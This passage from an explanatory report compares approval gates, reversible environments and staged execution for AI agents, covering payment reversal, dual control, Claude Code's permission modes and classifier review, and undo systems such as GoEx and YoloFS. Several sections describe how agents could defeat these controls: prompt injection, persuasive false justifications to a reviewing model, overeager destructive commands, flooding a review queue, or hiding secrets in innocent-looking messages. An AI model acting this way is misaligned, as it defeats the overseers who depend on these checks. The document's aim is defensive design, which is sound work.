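| Authorisation hold | The merchant's claim on the reserved money | Until capture, or until the hold lapses after roughly five to thirty days | The merchant | The buyer, who cannot use the reserved amount |
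| Card dispute | Nothing | Usually 120 days, and up to 540 for some undelivered goods | The buyer's bank, then the network if the banks disagree | The merchant after a chargeback, or the buyer's bank if the merchant contests |
| Consumer bank debit | Nothing | 60 calendar days if unauthorised | The consumer's bank, on her signed statement | The consumer until her bank credits her, then the business that collected the money |
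| Business bank debit | Nothing | Two banking days, or later by agreement | The paying firm's bank, then the collecting firm's bank | The paying firm until the return |
| Cheque hold | The depositor's use of the money | Until the other bank can no longer refuse the cheque, which may be after the hold ends | The bank that has to pay the cheque | The depositor |
| Delayed payout or reserve | The merchant's receipt of the money | Days for ordinary payouts, and often six months for reserves | The payment processor | The merchant |
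| Escrow | The seller's receipt of the money | Until release | The buyer, or an arbitrator or court | The buyer, who has paid, and the seller, who has shipped |

With card disputes and debit returns, the seller gets paid promptly, and the cost of reversal falls mainly on the few payments that go wrong. Holds and escrow delay every payment they cover, but they keep the money available in case it has to be returned. Card processors combine the two approaches by paying familiar merchants quickly and holding reserves from unfamiliar ones.

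### Reversible payments on top of final ones

Card buyers can reverse a payment months later even though banks insist on final settlement. The chargeback leaves the original settlement in place and sends a new payment in the other direction.

Suppose that on day 3 customers of the buyer's bank owe merchants at the shop's bank $5 million, including $200 for the chair, and that $4.6 million is due the other way. The buyer's bank pays the difference of $400,000, and this payment is final. On day 35, the shop's bank owes the buyer's bank $300,000 from that day's purchases, and the chargeback raises this to $300,200. The chargeback doesn't reopen the day 3 settlement, so any bank that received money that day can go on using it.

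When a New York bank used its right of recall in 1974, it cancelled a payment that the recipient had relied on. A $200 chargeback instead creates a new debt for the shop's bank, under rules the bank accepted when it joined the network. The bank must pay even if the shop has spent the money, so the loss goes no further than the bank, and a carpenter whom the shop paid with the $200 can keep it.

This arrangement works because the bank in the middle is much larger than any one dispute. It would not have saved Bank B, which was $55 million short after Bank A revoked its payment, because a new $60 million debt to Bank A would have left the same shortfall. Reversible payments therefore suit large numbers of small purchases, with a solvent institution backing each seller. The arguments for finality still hold between banks, where a single payment can exceed the recipient's spare cash.

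### Compensation, and the mistakes it leaves out

Of these mechanisms, only voiding an authorisation comes close to restoring the original state. The reservation disappears, no money has moved, and the buyer has the same credit limit as before. The others mostly compensate and, like the caterer's refund, leave extra entries and fees behind.

The dispute also stays on the shop's record at Visa, and this permanent record helps Visa find bad merchants that no check at the time of sale would have exposed. According to Chargeflow, Visa's monitoring programme in most regions flags a merchant when fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5 per cent of its online card sales and number at least 1,500 in a month. A small dishonest shop with 50 disputes a month would stay below that threshold, so Visa has to rely on the shop's bank to notice it.

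Compensation also requires a rule that obliges somebody to pay, and the existing rules mainly cover theft, processing errors and sellers who break their promises. If the agent orders ten chairs instead of one, and the shop delivers ten good chairs, the shop has kept its promise. The buyer will struggle to call the charge unauthorised, because the test under Regulation Z is whether the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and she gave the agent her card for this purpose. Courts have not yet settled how those words apply to software. In practice she will depend on the shop's returns policy.

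A firm whose agent makes the same mistake has less legal protection, because the billing-error rules in Regulation Z and the error rules in Regulation E protect consumers. A business that pays by card or bank transfer depends mostly on network rules and its contract with the bank. Before giving an agent a way to pay, the firm can check which of the agent's likely mistakes those terms cover.

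## The case for checking before acting: four-eyes control and agent approval

Some actions are hard or impossible to reverse, so a safeguard has to work before they take effect, and a gate is the simplest one available. A chargeback can return $200 to a buyer whose chair never arrived, but no similar process can recover a customer list that an agent has emailed to a stranger. The firm can ask the stranger to delete the file, but it will never know whether they did. A leaked password is a little less bad because the firm can change it, though a thief who has already used it keeps whatever they took. A settled wire transfer is often just as hard to get back.

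A gate also spares other people the trouble of a repair. If the bookkeeper stops the mistaken $48,000 payment, the caterer never hears about it. Sometimes a good payment will be blocked by mistake, but this is usually easy to fix because the firm can send it an hour later. Delays are harder to fix when time matters, since an agent that has to wait for permission to sell a falling share may lose more money than the check saves.

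A gate also needs no cooperation from the system at the other end. The firm can't add an undo button to the caterer's bank or inbox, but it can decide what its own agent sends there.

Approval also makes a particular person answerable for each payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, warns that responsibility can become diffuse when many companies contribute to an agent. A named approver prevents this if she has the time and information to refuse, but a bookkeeper who gets 200 requests in an afternoon is only nominally responsible for them.

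### How four-eyes control works in a bank payment

Four-eyes control, which US banks usually call dual control, requires one person to prepare a payment and a different person to approve it. Suppose the firm's agent prepares a wire for the caterer's $480 invoice but enters $48,000. The table shows how the firm and its bank might handle it.

| Step | Who does it | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
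| Set up users and limits | An administrator who cannot make payments | An employee who wants both roles |
| Enter the payment | The agent, whose credentials only let it prepare payments | Nothing yet |
| Run automatic checks | The bank's software | An amount over the limit, or a new payee |
| Call the payee | The bookkeeper, on a number from an earlier invoice | Forged bank details |
| Approve the payment | The owner, with her own credentials and the original invoice | The two extra zeros |
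| Reconcile the account | Another employee, from the bank's records | Any error that got through, though too late to stop a wire |

Most of these steps correspond to controls in the FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a manual for examiners at one of the main US bank supervisors. Examiners check that nobody who can send wires has more than one set of credentials, and that administrators who create user accounts cannot make payments themselves. Otherwise one dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen password, could both prepare and approve a payment.

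The approver also needs a source of information independent of the agent. If the owner reads only the agent's summary, which repeats the $48,000 figure, she will see no discrepancy. She has to compare the payment with the invoice.

Small organisations struggle to find enough people for four-eyes control. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), guidance for examiners of US credit unions, recommends that larger credit unions use different employees to start, approve and reconcile a wire. A credit union with few staff may ask a board member to approve wires instead. An agent could help a firm with a single bookkeeper by preparing payments for the bookkeeper to approve. This protects the firm from the agent's mistakes, but a dishonest bookkeeper could still instruct the agent to prepare a fraudulent payment and then approve it.

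Supervisors mostly discuss call-backs as a way for a bank to confirm that a wire request came from its customer. Firms also call payees. When a supplier's bank details change, a firm calls the supplier to confirm the change, using a number it already had because the number on a forged invoice will reach the forger.

The automatic name checks now required in the euro area catch some of the same forgeries. These checks matter because banks route money by account number. In the United States, Article 4A lets the recipient's bank rely on the number even if the order names someone else, unless the bank knows about the mismatch.

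US supervisors listed further controls for business customers in 2011 guidance, which they have since updated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), these included lists of approved payees, confirmation through a separate channel, and limits on both single payments and total exposure. The limit on total exposure matters particularly for agents, because an agent stuck in a loop could pay $900 fifty times, or $45,000, without exceeding a limit of $1,000 per payment.

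The same guidance called for dual control over riskier online functions. A business that declines dual control may have to bear the loss from a fraud. NextGen Financial Services Report's *An Enhanced Standard of Commercial Reasonableness for Security Procedures* (2021) discusses *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth*, in which thieves electronically moved money out of a company's account after the company had refused the bank's offer of dual control. The court left the loss with the company, partly because it found the bank's security procedures commercially reasonable.

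Separate credentials also help when an attacker takes over an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company reviews this access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate because the actions carry the agent's identity. If the agent could only prepare payments, the attacker would still need a human to approve each one.

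### The gates on AI agents

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent products in use as of April 2026. Of these, 15 ask people to approve actions as they come up, 16 let users set boundaries on what the agent can reach, and 14 let users write rules for it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, combines all three. The company's *Choose a permission mode* explains how they fit together.

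In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. This is the closest equivalent to four-eyes control, because the agent prepares an action and a person approves it. The constant interruptions may lead people to approve actions without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

Rules settle some of these decisions in advance. A user can allow an action, forbid it, or require Claude Code to ask every time. A "deny" rule holds in every mode, including one that skips nearly all other checks. Rules are fast and predictable, but they cannot account for circumstances. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all temporary files in a project folder, which may be safe or unsafe depending on how the user works.

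A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an action can reach once it runs. If the sandbox has no network connection, the agent cannot email the customer list. But an agent that has to pay the caterer needs a connection to the payment service, and each connection takes work to configure and weakens the isolation.

Plan approval puts the check at the start of a task. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the user's files until the user approves the plan. One approval can then cover dozens of actions, but a plan leaves out details. For example, an owner who approves "pay this week's invoices" has not seen the amounts the agent will enter.

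Any permission can also go out of date. If a system checks an agent's access only at start-up, an attacker who takes control later can use that earlier approval, which ASD's ACSC and its partners call a stale "allow" decision. They recommend checking access each time the agent uses it.

### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic found that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and built auto mode as an alternative for people tempted to turn the prompts off. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run. Auto mode is now the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans.

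Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user wanted while trying to help, or misjudge what an action will affect. Text planted in a web page or file may hijack it (prompt injection). The agent may also pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice. Blocking the action prevents the harm in all four cases, so the classifier does not have to identify the cause.

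Most actions never reach the classifier. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in the firm's invoicing program and "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of the code). The developer has set one "allow" rule for running the tests and one "ask" rule for uploading code.

| What the agent tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read the program | It goes ahead, because reading changes nothing |
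| Edit a file in the project folder | It goes ahead, because the developer can review the edit later |
| Run the tests | It goes ahead under the "allow" rule |
| Upload the corrected code | The developer gets a prompt under the "ask" rule |
| Delete the old branches on the shared server | The classifier reviews the command and blocks it |

The last row comes from Anthropic's log of real incidents. The agent issued a command to delete the shared branches whose names matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

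When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends "allow" rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would bypass the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the user's file of standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent might produce a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved a deletion. An owner takes the same precaution by checking the invoice instead of the agent's summary. Anthropic removes the results because hostile instructions usually arrive in the web pages and files the agent reads. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

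Under this design, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, but the classifier then did worse on a test set of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

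The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, it goes over the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The quick first stage keeps costs down, and the second removes most of the false alarms. In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. The second stage also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first would have stopped.

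When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. The user also gets a notification and can approve the action by hand. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, usually nobody is there to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

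Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", meaning don't upload code, the classifier blocks uploads until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the restriction can be lost if the message containing it is removed. Anthropic therefore advises users to write a "deny" rule if they need a guarantee.

Wang and colleagues doubt that a model can do this job without people. They argue that an attack that fools the agent may also fool the model that reviews it, and that a request often leaves out information that only the user has. Auto mode partly addresses the first objection by keeping web pages and files away from the classifier. The second is harder to answer, because in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

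Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice, since none of the 21 products they examined used a model to check actions against the user's intent. That part of their argument no longer holds, because auto mode does something very close to this. But Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### Where the law requires human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (*Article 14*, European Commission online edition). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy. The article does not require a person to approve every action, and because it includes reversing output, the law does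 not rely solely on approval before the system acts.

Article 14 comes closest to four-eyes control in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's explanation, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to the significant consequences of a wrong match. The two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not cover some of the uses where a wrong match does the most harm.

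None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only pays a firm's invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

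### Limiting gates to a few actions

The obvious objection to gates is that they slow work down. If the firm's agent makes 400 tool calls a day and each takes two minutes to review, somebody has to spend more than 13 hours a day approving them, and the firm would be better off paying its invoices without the agent.

Defenders of gates reply that most actions don't need one. IMDA accepts that constant human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, and recommends requiring approval at significant checkpoints, such as before deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. If only six of the firm's 400 daily calls are payments over $1,000 or to new recipients, the reviews take 12 minutes a day.

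According to the news site TechInformed, the six cyber security agencies similarly want people to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, since an attacker could use such a request to hide their other actions.

People may also answer requests better when there are fewer of them. Wang and colleagues compare agent prompts to the security warnings in web browsers, which most people used to click through. More people heeded the warnings after researchers made them simpler and less frequent and made the safe choice the default.

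The firm still has to choose the right six actions. A $1,000 threshold would not stop a $900 payment to a forger who had got onto the list of known payees, or an email with the customer list attached.

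## The case for making an agent's environment reversible

Whichever six calls the firm reviews, some bad calls will get through, because nobody reviewed them or the reviewer made a mistake. Advocates of reversible environments want the firm to plan for those calls. They would let the agent take most actions without asking, as long as someone can hold back or undo the results.

### From word processors to AI agents

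The idea began with software for people. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman included "permit easy reversal of actions" in *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* because people worry less and explore more when they know they can undo an error. In 2007, the designer Aza Raskin went further in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. People click through "Are you sure?" boxes out of habit, so he wanted programs to delete a file immediately and offer to restore it instead of showing a warning.

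Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, applied the idea to operators, the staff who run large computer systems and whose errors cause roughly 20 to 50 per cent of outages. They built a layer around an ordinary email server to record every user's requests. If an operator set up a spam filter wrongly, she could return the server to its earlier state, fix the filter, and replay the requests. Users kept the mail that had arrived in the meantime, which they would have lost if she had restored a backup instead.

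Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to AI agents in *GoEx*. They treat the language model as untrusted. Their software carries out the model's actions, and a person then judges the results and undoes any bad ones. They call this "post-facto validation". When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, the software limits the damage by restricting which accounts the agent can use. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

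Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treat rollback as infrastructure that many people could share. They compare training an agent to training a driver, and systems such as rollback to traffic lights and emergency lanes. For example, if a hijacked agent sends a message that hijacks other agents, the messaging system's operator could withdraw the message before it spreads. Two people could also agree that a trade between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards.

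Chan and colleagues add that rollback is useful even if few people adopt it, whereas a communication protocol works only if both sides use it. This argument holds for a firm's own files but is weaker for payments, which the firm cannot reverse alone.

miclchen's staging layer is the broadest proposal, because it would cover every service the agent uses. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, would go through at once, and irreversible ones, such as purchases, would each need explicit approval.

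### Judging results instead of proposals

Patil and colleagues argue that people can usually judge what an action did more easily than they can predict it from a proposal. They write that it is better to taste a cake than to check the recipe. They concede that an audit report may be different. A report can look convincing even if the auditor skipped half the work, so someone has to check how the auditor produced it.

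*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from bookkeeping. An agent asks to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", and the firm's software approves the request. The change triggers a database rule that adds a notification nobody approved. The database reports success, and a reviewer who sees only the agent's request will not learn about the notification.

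Their program, EffectMatch, makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed, and compares the list with what the firm approved. Here it finds the extra notification and cancels both changes. In tests on twelve business tasks, with 39 combinations of task and planted fault, EffectMatch rejected every faulty result and let all the correct ones through.

This is good evidence for looking at results, but the results were still provisional, so it supports staging actions more than undoing them afterwards. The method also needs someone to write down the right result in advance. If the firm's records already wrongly list $48,000 for the caterer, a payment of that amount will match them.

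### Wider permissions

A firm that fears one bad email may give its agent read-only access to the mailbox, or no access at all. miclchen argues that people would grant wider access if they knew every email would wait as a draft. In one example, a recruiting agent reads 15 emails, drafts eight replies, books three interviews, updates five candidates' records and writes a message to the hiring manager. The 17 changes wait in a queue, and miclchen estimates that a person could review them in three to five minutes, although they represent an hour of the agent's work.

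That allows 11 to 18 seconds per change, which is enough to spot a wrong recipient but perhaps not a wrong salary. Wider access also gives the agent more chances to make mistakes. If the firm uses the extra protection to give the agent twice as much to do, it may get more work done but suffer no less harm.

### Changing the environment instead of the agent

Researchers have also tried to train agents to prefer reversible actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. At each step, their agent receives

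task reward − β × d

where d measures how far the agent's action has closed off future options, and β sets how much this matters. To find d, they compare the state of the world after the action with the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing at that step. For each possible state, they work out how much harder it has become to reach, and d is the average. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

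Suppose a small world has ten possible states, all of which the agent could still reach after waiting. If it takes a shortcut that breaks a vase, it can never again reach the four states in which the vase is intact. Then d is 4/10, or 0.4, and if β is 10, the penalty is four points. The agent walks around the vase if the shortcut is worth only one point. It would still break eggs to make an omelette worth 20 points if breaking them also carried a four-point penalty.

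A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can still get back to the comparison state. Krakovna and colleagues rejected it because it would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, treats a later proposal, the "future tasks approach", as a variant of Krakovna and colleagues' measure.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in simple grid worlds. The penalty works only through the agent's choices, so the agent has to recognise which actions close off options and keep avoiding them, even in unfamiliar situations or when a web page contains hostile instructions. A reversible environment does not depend on the agent's choices. A mail system that turns every outgoing message into a draft does so whether the agent is careful, confused or hijacked.

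The firm can easily lose this independence by giving the agent credentials that also let it approve drafts or empty the trash, because the firm is then relying on the agent's judgement again. The two approaches can work together, since an agent trained to keep options open would move a file to the trash even when it could delete the file outright.

### An expected-loss comparison

To compare a gate with a reversible environment using invented figures, suppose an agent attempts 100 bad actions in a year and each would cost $1,000. The gate misses 20 of them. In the reversible environment, people can undo 80 and notice 90 per cent of those in time, so they undo 72 at a cost of $50 each.

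| Safeguard | What happens to the 100 bad actions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 100 do full harm | $100,000 |
| Gate | 80 are stopped and 20 do full harm | $20,000 |
| Reversible environment | 72 are undone and 28 do full harm | $31,600 |
| Both, failing independently | 80 are stopped, and on average 14.4 are undone and 5.6 do full harm | $6,320 |
| Both, if the gate misses exactly the irreversible actions | 80 are stopped and 20 do full harm | $20,000 |

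The gate does slightly better here, but the reversible environment would match it if people undid about 84 of the 100 actions instead of 72. The comparison also ignores running costs. Checking 15,000 harmless actions at $1 each would raise the gate's total to $35,000, but building the reversible layer and reviewing the agent's work also cost money.

Differences in the cost of bad actions matter more. Suppose the 20 irreversible actions cost $4,000 each and the other 80 cost $250 each, so that the total without safeguards is still $100,000. The reversible environment now leaves a loss of $85,600, of which $80,000 comes from actions that nobody can undo. A gate that misses a fifth of each kind still leaves a loss of $20,000.

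To use this comparison for a real agent, a firm would need to know how many bad actions its gate misses, how many of those can be undone, and how many are noticed in time. It would also need to know the full cost of undoing an action, including costs to other people, and the harm from each kind of mistake. Common agent tests don't measure most of this. *Always-On Agents* points out that two of them, AppWorld and τ-bench, score whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

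### Safeguards that fail together

The firm would also need to know how often the safeguards fail on the same action, because that determines whether the combined loss is nearer $6,320 or $20,000. Dung and Mai (2025) show how large the effect can be in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed in the same cases, so nine of them would add no protection.

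In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often two gates both missed the same action, using 560 agent actions that a gate should block. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. If their errors were independent, they would both have missed 1.1 per cent, but they both missed 5.2 per cent. When an AI judge was paired with a set of fixed rules, both missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

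In an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, reported in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), programs written by different AI models also failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

Yang's results suggest that safeguards fail more independently when they work differently, which is a reason to add an undo to a gate. A backup restores a deleted file whether or not the deletion looked harmless to the reviewer. But Yang tested only gates, and did so without an attacker who adapted to them. miclchen proposes testing gates and reversal together against an agent that is trying to do harm.

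Yang also found that a safeguard's success rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. Extra rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that had got past any group of three AI judges. Similarly, a firm needs to know what share of the bad actions that get past its gate can be undone. Knowing that it can undo 80 per cent of all bad actions does not help it much.

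Noticing a mistake also takes judgement, often from the same person who made it. If the bookkeeper who approved a payment later checks the bank statement, she may accept the payment again. Suppose 20 bad actions get past her, 16 of them are reversible, and she notices only half of those 16. The loss is then $12,400, almost twice what it would be if approving a bad action didn't make her less likely to notice it later. Having another employee reconcile the account reduces this risk.

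The $20,000 case is most likely when someone chooses the action deliberately. miclchen replies that a reversible environment still gives an attacker fewer ways to do lasting harm and monitors fewer actions to watch, but says this "needs to be demonstrated, not assumed". A hostile agent could also exploit the queue by submitting harmless actions until the reviewer stops reading closely, or by splitting a secret across three innocent-looking messages.

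### Leaks and outside effects

miclchen accepts that reversal cannot recover disclosed information, such as a confidential figure that an agent has hidden in the title of a meeting. Staging helps only if the reviewer recognises the figure before the invitation goes out. miclchen's answer is to rely on access controls and monitoring for this threat, since an agent cannot leak a file it has never been able to open.

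Effects outside the firm's own systems are a wider problem, because a request to another company's service may set off further actions there. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, since restoring a file on one's own computer does not withdraw a software release. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state before any destructive action so it can be restored if every check fails, but concedes that this may not help with sent emails or calls to outside services.

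miclchen would almost always require explicit approval for an email to an outsider. This is sensible, but it brings back the gate for much of what the caterer's agent does, since both the payment and the receipt leave the firm. miclchen's broader reply is that most agent failures today are honest mistakes, such as editing the wrong document, and that reversal suits these well. That seems plausible, though miclchen offers it as an intuition and gives no count.

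### When the agent thinks a staged email was sent

An agent that mistakes a staged action for a finished one can send a premature receipt or cause messages to arrive out of order. Suppose it emails a job candidate, then writes a follow-up while the first email is still in the queue. The reviewer approves both, but the follow-up arrives first and makes no sense.

miclchen suggests two remedies. The system can tell the agent that the email is pending, which makes the agent's task more complicated. Or it can show the agent a simulated world in which the email has gone out, and reconcile the two later. This works until the reviewer rejects an email on which the agent has already based ten further steps.

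Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured how much worse an agent does when its record doesn't match the world. They paused an agent just after it had changed a database in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They then varied whether the change was actually in the database and whether it appeared in the agent's record. Two AI models continued from there, in 1,040 runs. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

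| | The change had happened | The change had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| The record reported success | 49% | 28% |
| The record reported failure | 38% | 45% |

A false report of success therefore lowered performance by 17 percentage points. A false report of failure led to repeated work, which in the case of a payment would mean paying twice. In tasks where the change had added a new entry, one of the models added it again in 51 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent when the record correctly reported success.

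These results support telling the agent the truth, but they do not settle the choice between miclchen's remedies. Pakhomov and colleagues did not test a "pending" message, and their success and failure messages differed in more than accuracy. In their experiment, an agent could discover that the record was false by looking at the database, whereas in a good simulation it would not see the difference until the reviewer rejected something.

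In a second experiment, an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning task. When the researchers added a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, the models got 66 per cent of the next few entries right, compared with 51 per cent after an uninformative note. When the researchers rewrote the record as if the agent had entered the correct value, while leaving the wrong one in place, the share fell from 50 to 44 per cent. A system that rejects a staged email should probably note the rejection in the agent's record and leave the earlier entries unchanged.

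Brown and Patterson dealt with a similar problem for human senders. If their server could not deliver a message, it immediately notified the sender that the attempt had failed and that it would keep trying, typically for four hours. If it still could not deliver the message after that, it sent a final rejection. This gave the operator time to fix a faulty setting, and the server never told the sender that an undelivered message had arrived. A staging system could likewise notify the caterer's agent that the receipt is waiting for review and that the caterer has not yet seen it.

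## How staged execution and undo are built for AI agents

A system that holds an agent's email for review needs a place to store the email, a rule for when to send it, and a way to stop the agent from sending it by another route. Undoing a file edit is about as complicated. Several research groups have built such systems since 2024, mostly by adapting methods that database designers developed decades earlier.

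### Four techniques

Staging, which keeps an action's effects in a separate place until the commit, comes from database transactions. In Gray's 1981 account, a transaction either takes effect completely or leaves no visible trace, so an action that no computer can undo has to wait for the commit. Staging fails when the agent needs a real answer before it can continue. For example, if the next step requires a hotel's confirmation number, the hotel has to take the booking before the commit.

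A snapshot is a saved copy of the state at one moment. The system saves one at each step, usually storing only what has changed since the last, and undoes a step by loading the copy from before it. This doesn't require knowing what the step did, so snapshots suit actions whose effects are hard to trace, such as running an unfamiliar program. But they cover only what the system can save and load, so an agent restored to a point before it paid an invoice may pay it again, as in the caterer's example. To prevent this, *Always-On Agents* describes keeping a separate record of irreversible effects, which the system checks before replaying any step.

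*Sagas* (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, made compensating actions a general method. Some database jobs take hours, and locking every record they touch for that long would keep other users waiting. *Sagas* splits such a job into short transactions (T1, T2, T3 and so on), each of which commits as soon as it finishes and has its own compensating transaction (C1, C2, C3 and so on). If T3 fails after T1 and T2 have committed, the system runs C2 and then C1. Other users can see and act on the results of T1 and T2 before the system reverses them, and someone has to write every compensating transaction in advance.

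For each new kind of action, GoEx, software by Patil and colleagues, has the language model write an undo action. For databases and files, GoEx can first test the action and its undo on a small copy. It then records whether the undo worked, so the model should get each one wrong at most once. Even a simple undo can go wrong if details are missing. In the chat service Slack, "delete message" reverses "send message" only if the call also specifies how many messages to delete. For databases, GoEx can instead keep the transaction open until the user decides whether to commit it. This guarantees a correct undo, but it slows the database down and may keep other users waiting.

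The fourth technique is a timed delay. The system records the action with a release time and carries it out at that time unless someone cancels it, as Gmail does for up to 30 seconds. Nobody has to approve anything, so a delay takes little attention, but a mistake that nobody notices goes through. Suppose the firm's bookkeeper checks the queue at nine and four on weekdays. An email queued just after four waits 17 hours for her next check, or 65 hours over a weekend, so a one-hour delay would rarely help. A 65-hour delay would give her time to cancel every mistake she spots, but it would make email too slow for answering customers.

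### How YoloFS stages changes to files

Files are the easiest place to combine these techniques, because every change to them passes through one piece of software, the file system. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, then presented a file system for agents called YoloFS in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The name refers to "YOLO mode", in which users let an agent run without any approvals.

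YoloFS is a layer on top of the computer's ordinary file system. Every command the agent runs reads and writes files through this layer, so the agent cannot get around it by switching to a different delete command, as it could with a filter that checks commands for forbidden words.

Suppose the agent runs a formatter, a program that tidies the layout of code, on the firm's invoicing program. The formatter rewrites two source files as expected, but it also deletes two files of documentation. YoloFS handles this as follows:

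1. When the formatter opens a source file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store, and the formatter changes the copy.
2. When the formatter deletes a documentation file, YoloFS marks the file as absent but leaves the real one where it is.
3. A map in memory records what the agent should see at each changed location: the stored copy, an original file or nothing.
4. YoloFS adds each change to a journal, together with a note of what was there before.

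The agent now sees a project with two rewritten files and two missing ones, while the developer's real files are unchanged. Renaming a file changes only the map, so it is quick even for very large files.

After each command, YoloFS puts a marker in the journal, so the entries between two markers record the changes made by one command. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of those changes. If the agent decides that a formatter should not have deleted documentation, it can return to the marker before the command. YoloFS then rebuilds the map from the journal entries up to that marker. The file contents from that time still exist, because the first write to a staged file after each marker creates a new copy instead of overwriting the old one.

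This undoes a single command cleanly if the agent notices the problem at once. If the agent has run two more commands since, returning to the earlier marker also removes their changes. But YoloFS keeps the abandoned entries in the journal, so the agent can go forward again if going back was a mistake, and the developer can see what the agent tried.

Programmers already undo changes with Git, a program that records versions of a project. But Git tracks only selected files inside the project folder, and it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

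### Who can commit, and what still needs a gate

At the end of the session, the developer reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can do neither, because a hijacked agent could otherwise commit its own damage. YoloFS can distinguish the agent from the developer because any program the agent starts runs inside the staged view of the computer. It refuses requests from inside that view to commit changes, alter access rules or answer permission questions.

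Staging does not protect against reads. If a malicious script reads the developer's private login key, the read can't be undone. YoloFS therefore pauses a program when it tries to open such a file and asks the developer whether to allow it. The prompt shows the file and the operation, which tells the developer much more than the command would, because a build command looks harmless even if one of the components it uses contains a script that steals keys.

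The developer can turn the answer into a rule for that file or a whole folder. The possible rules are to allow everything, ask every time, ask only before writing, allow reading but not writing, or block everything. A file without its own rule follows the rule of the nearest folder above it that has one. If the developer does not answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

YoloFS covers only files. If a command sends an email or changes a record on another company's server, the effect is immediate, and the developer needs some other safeguard.

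### How well YoloFS worked in tests

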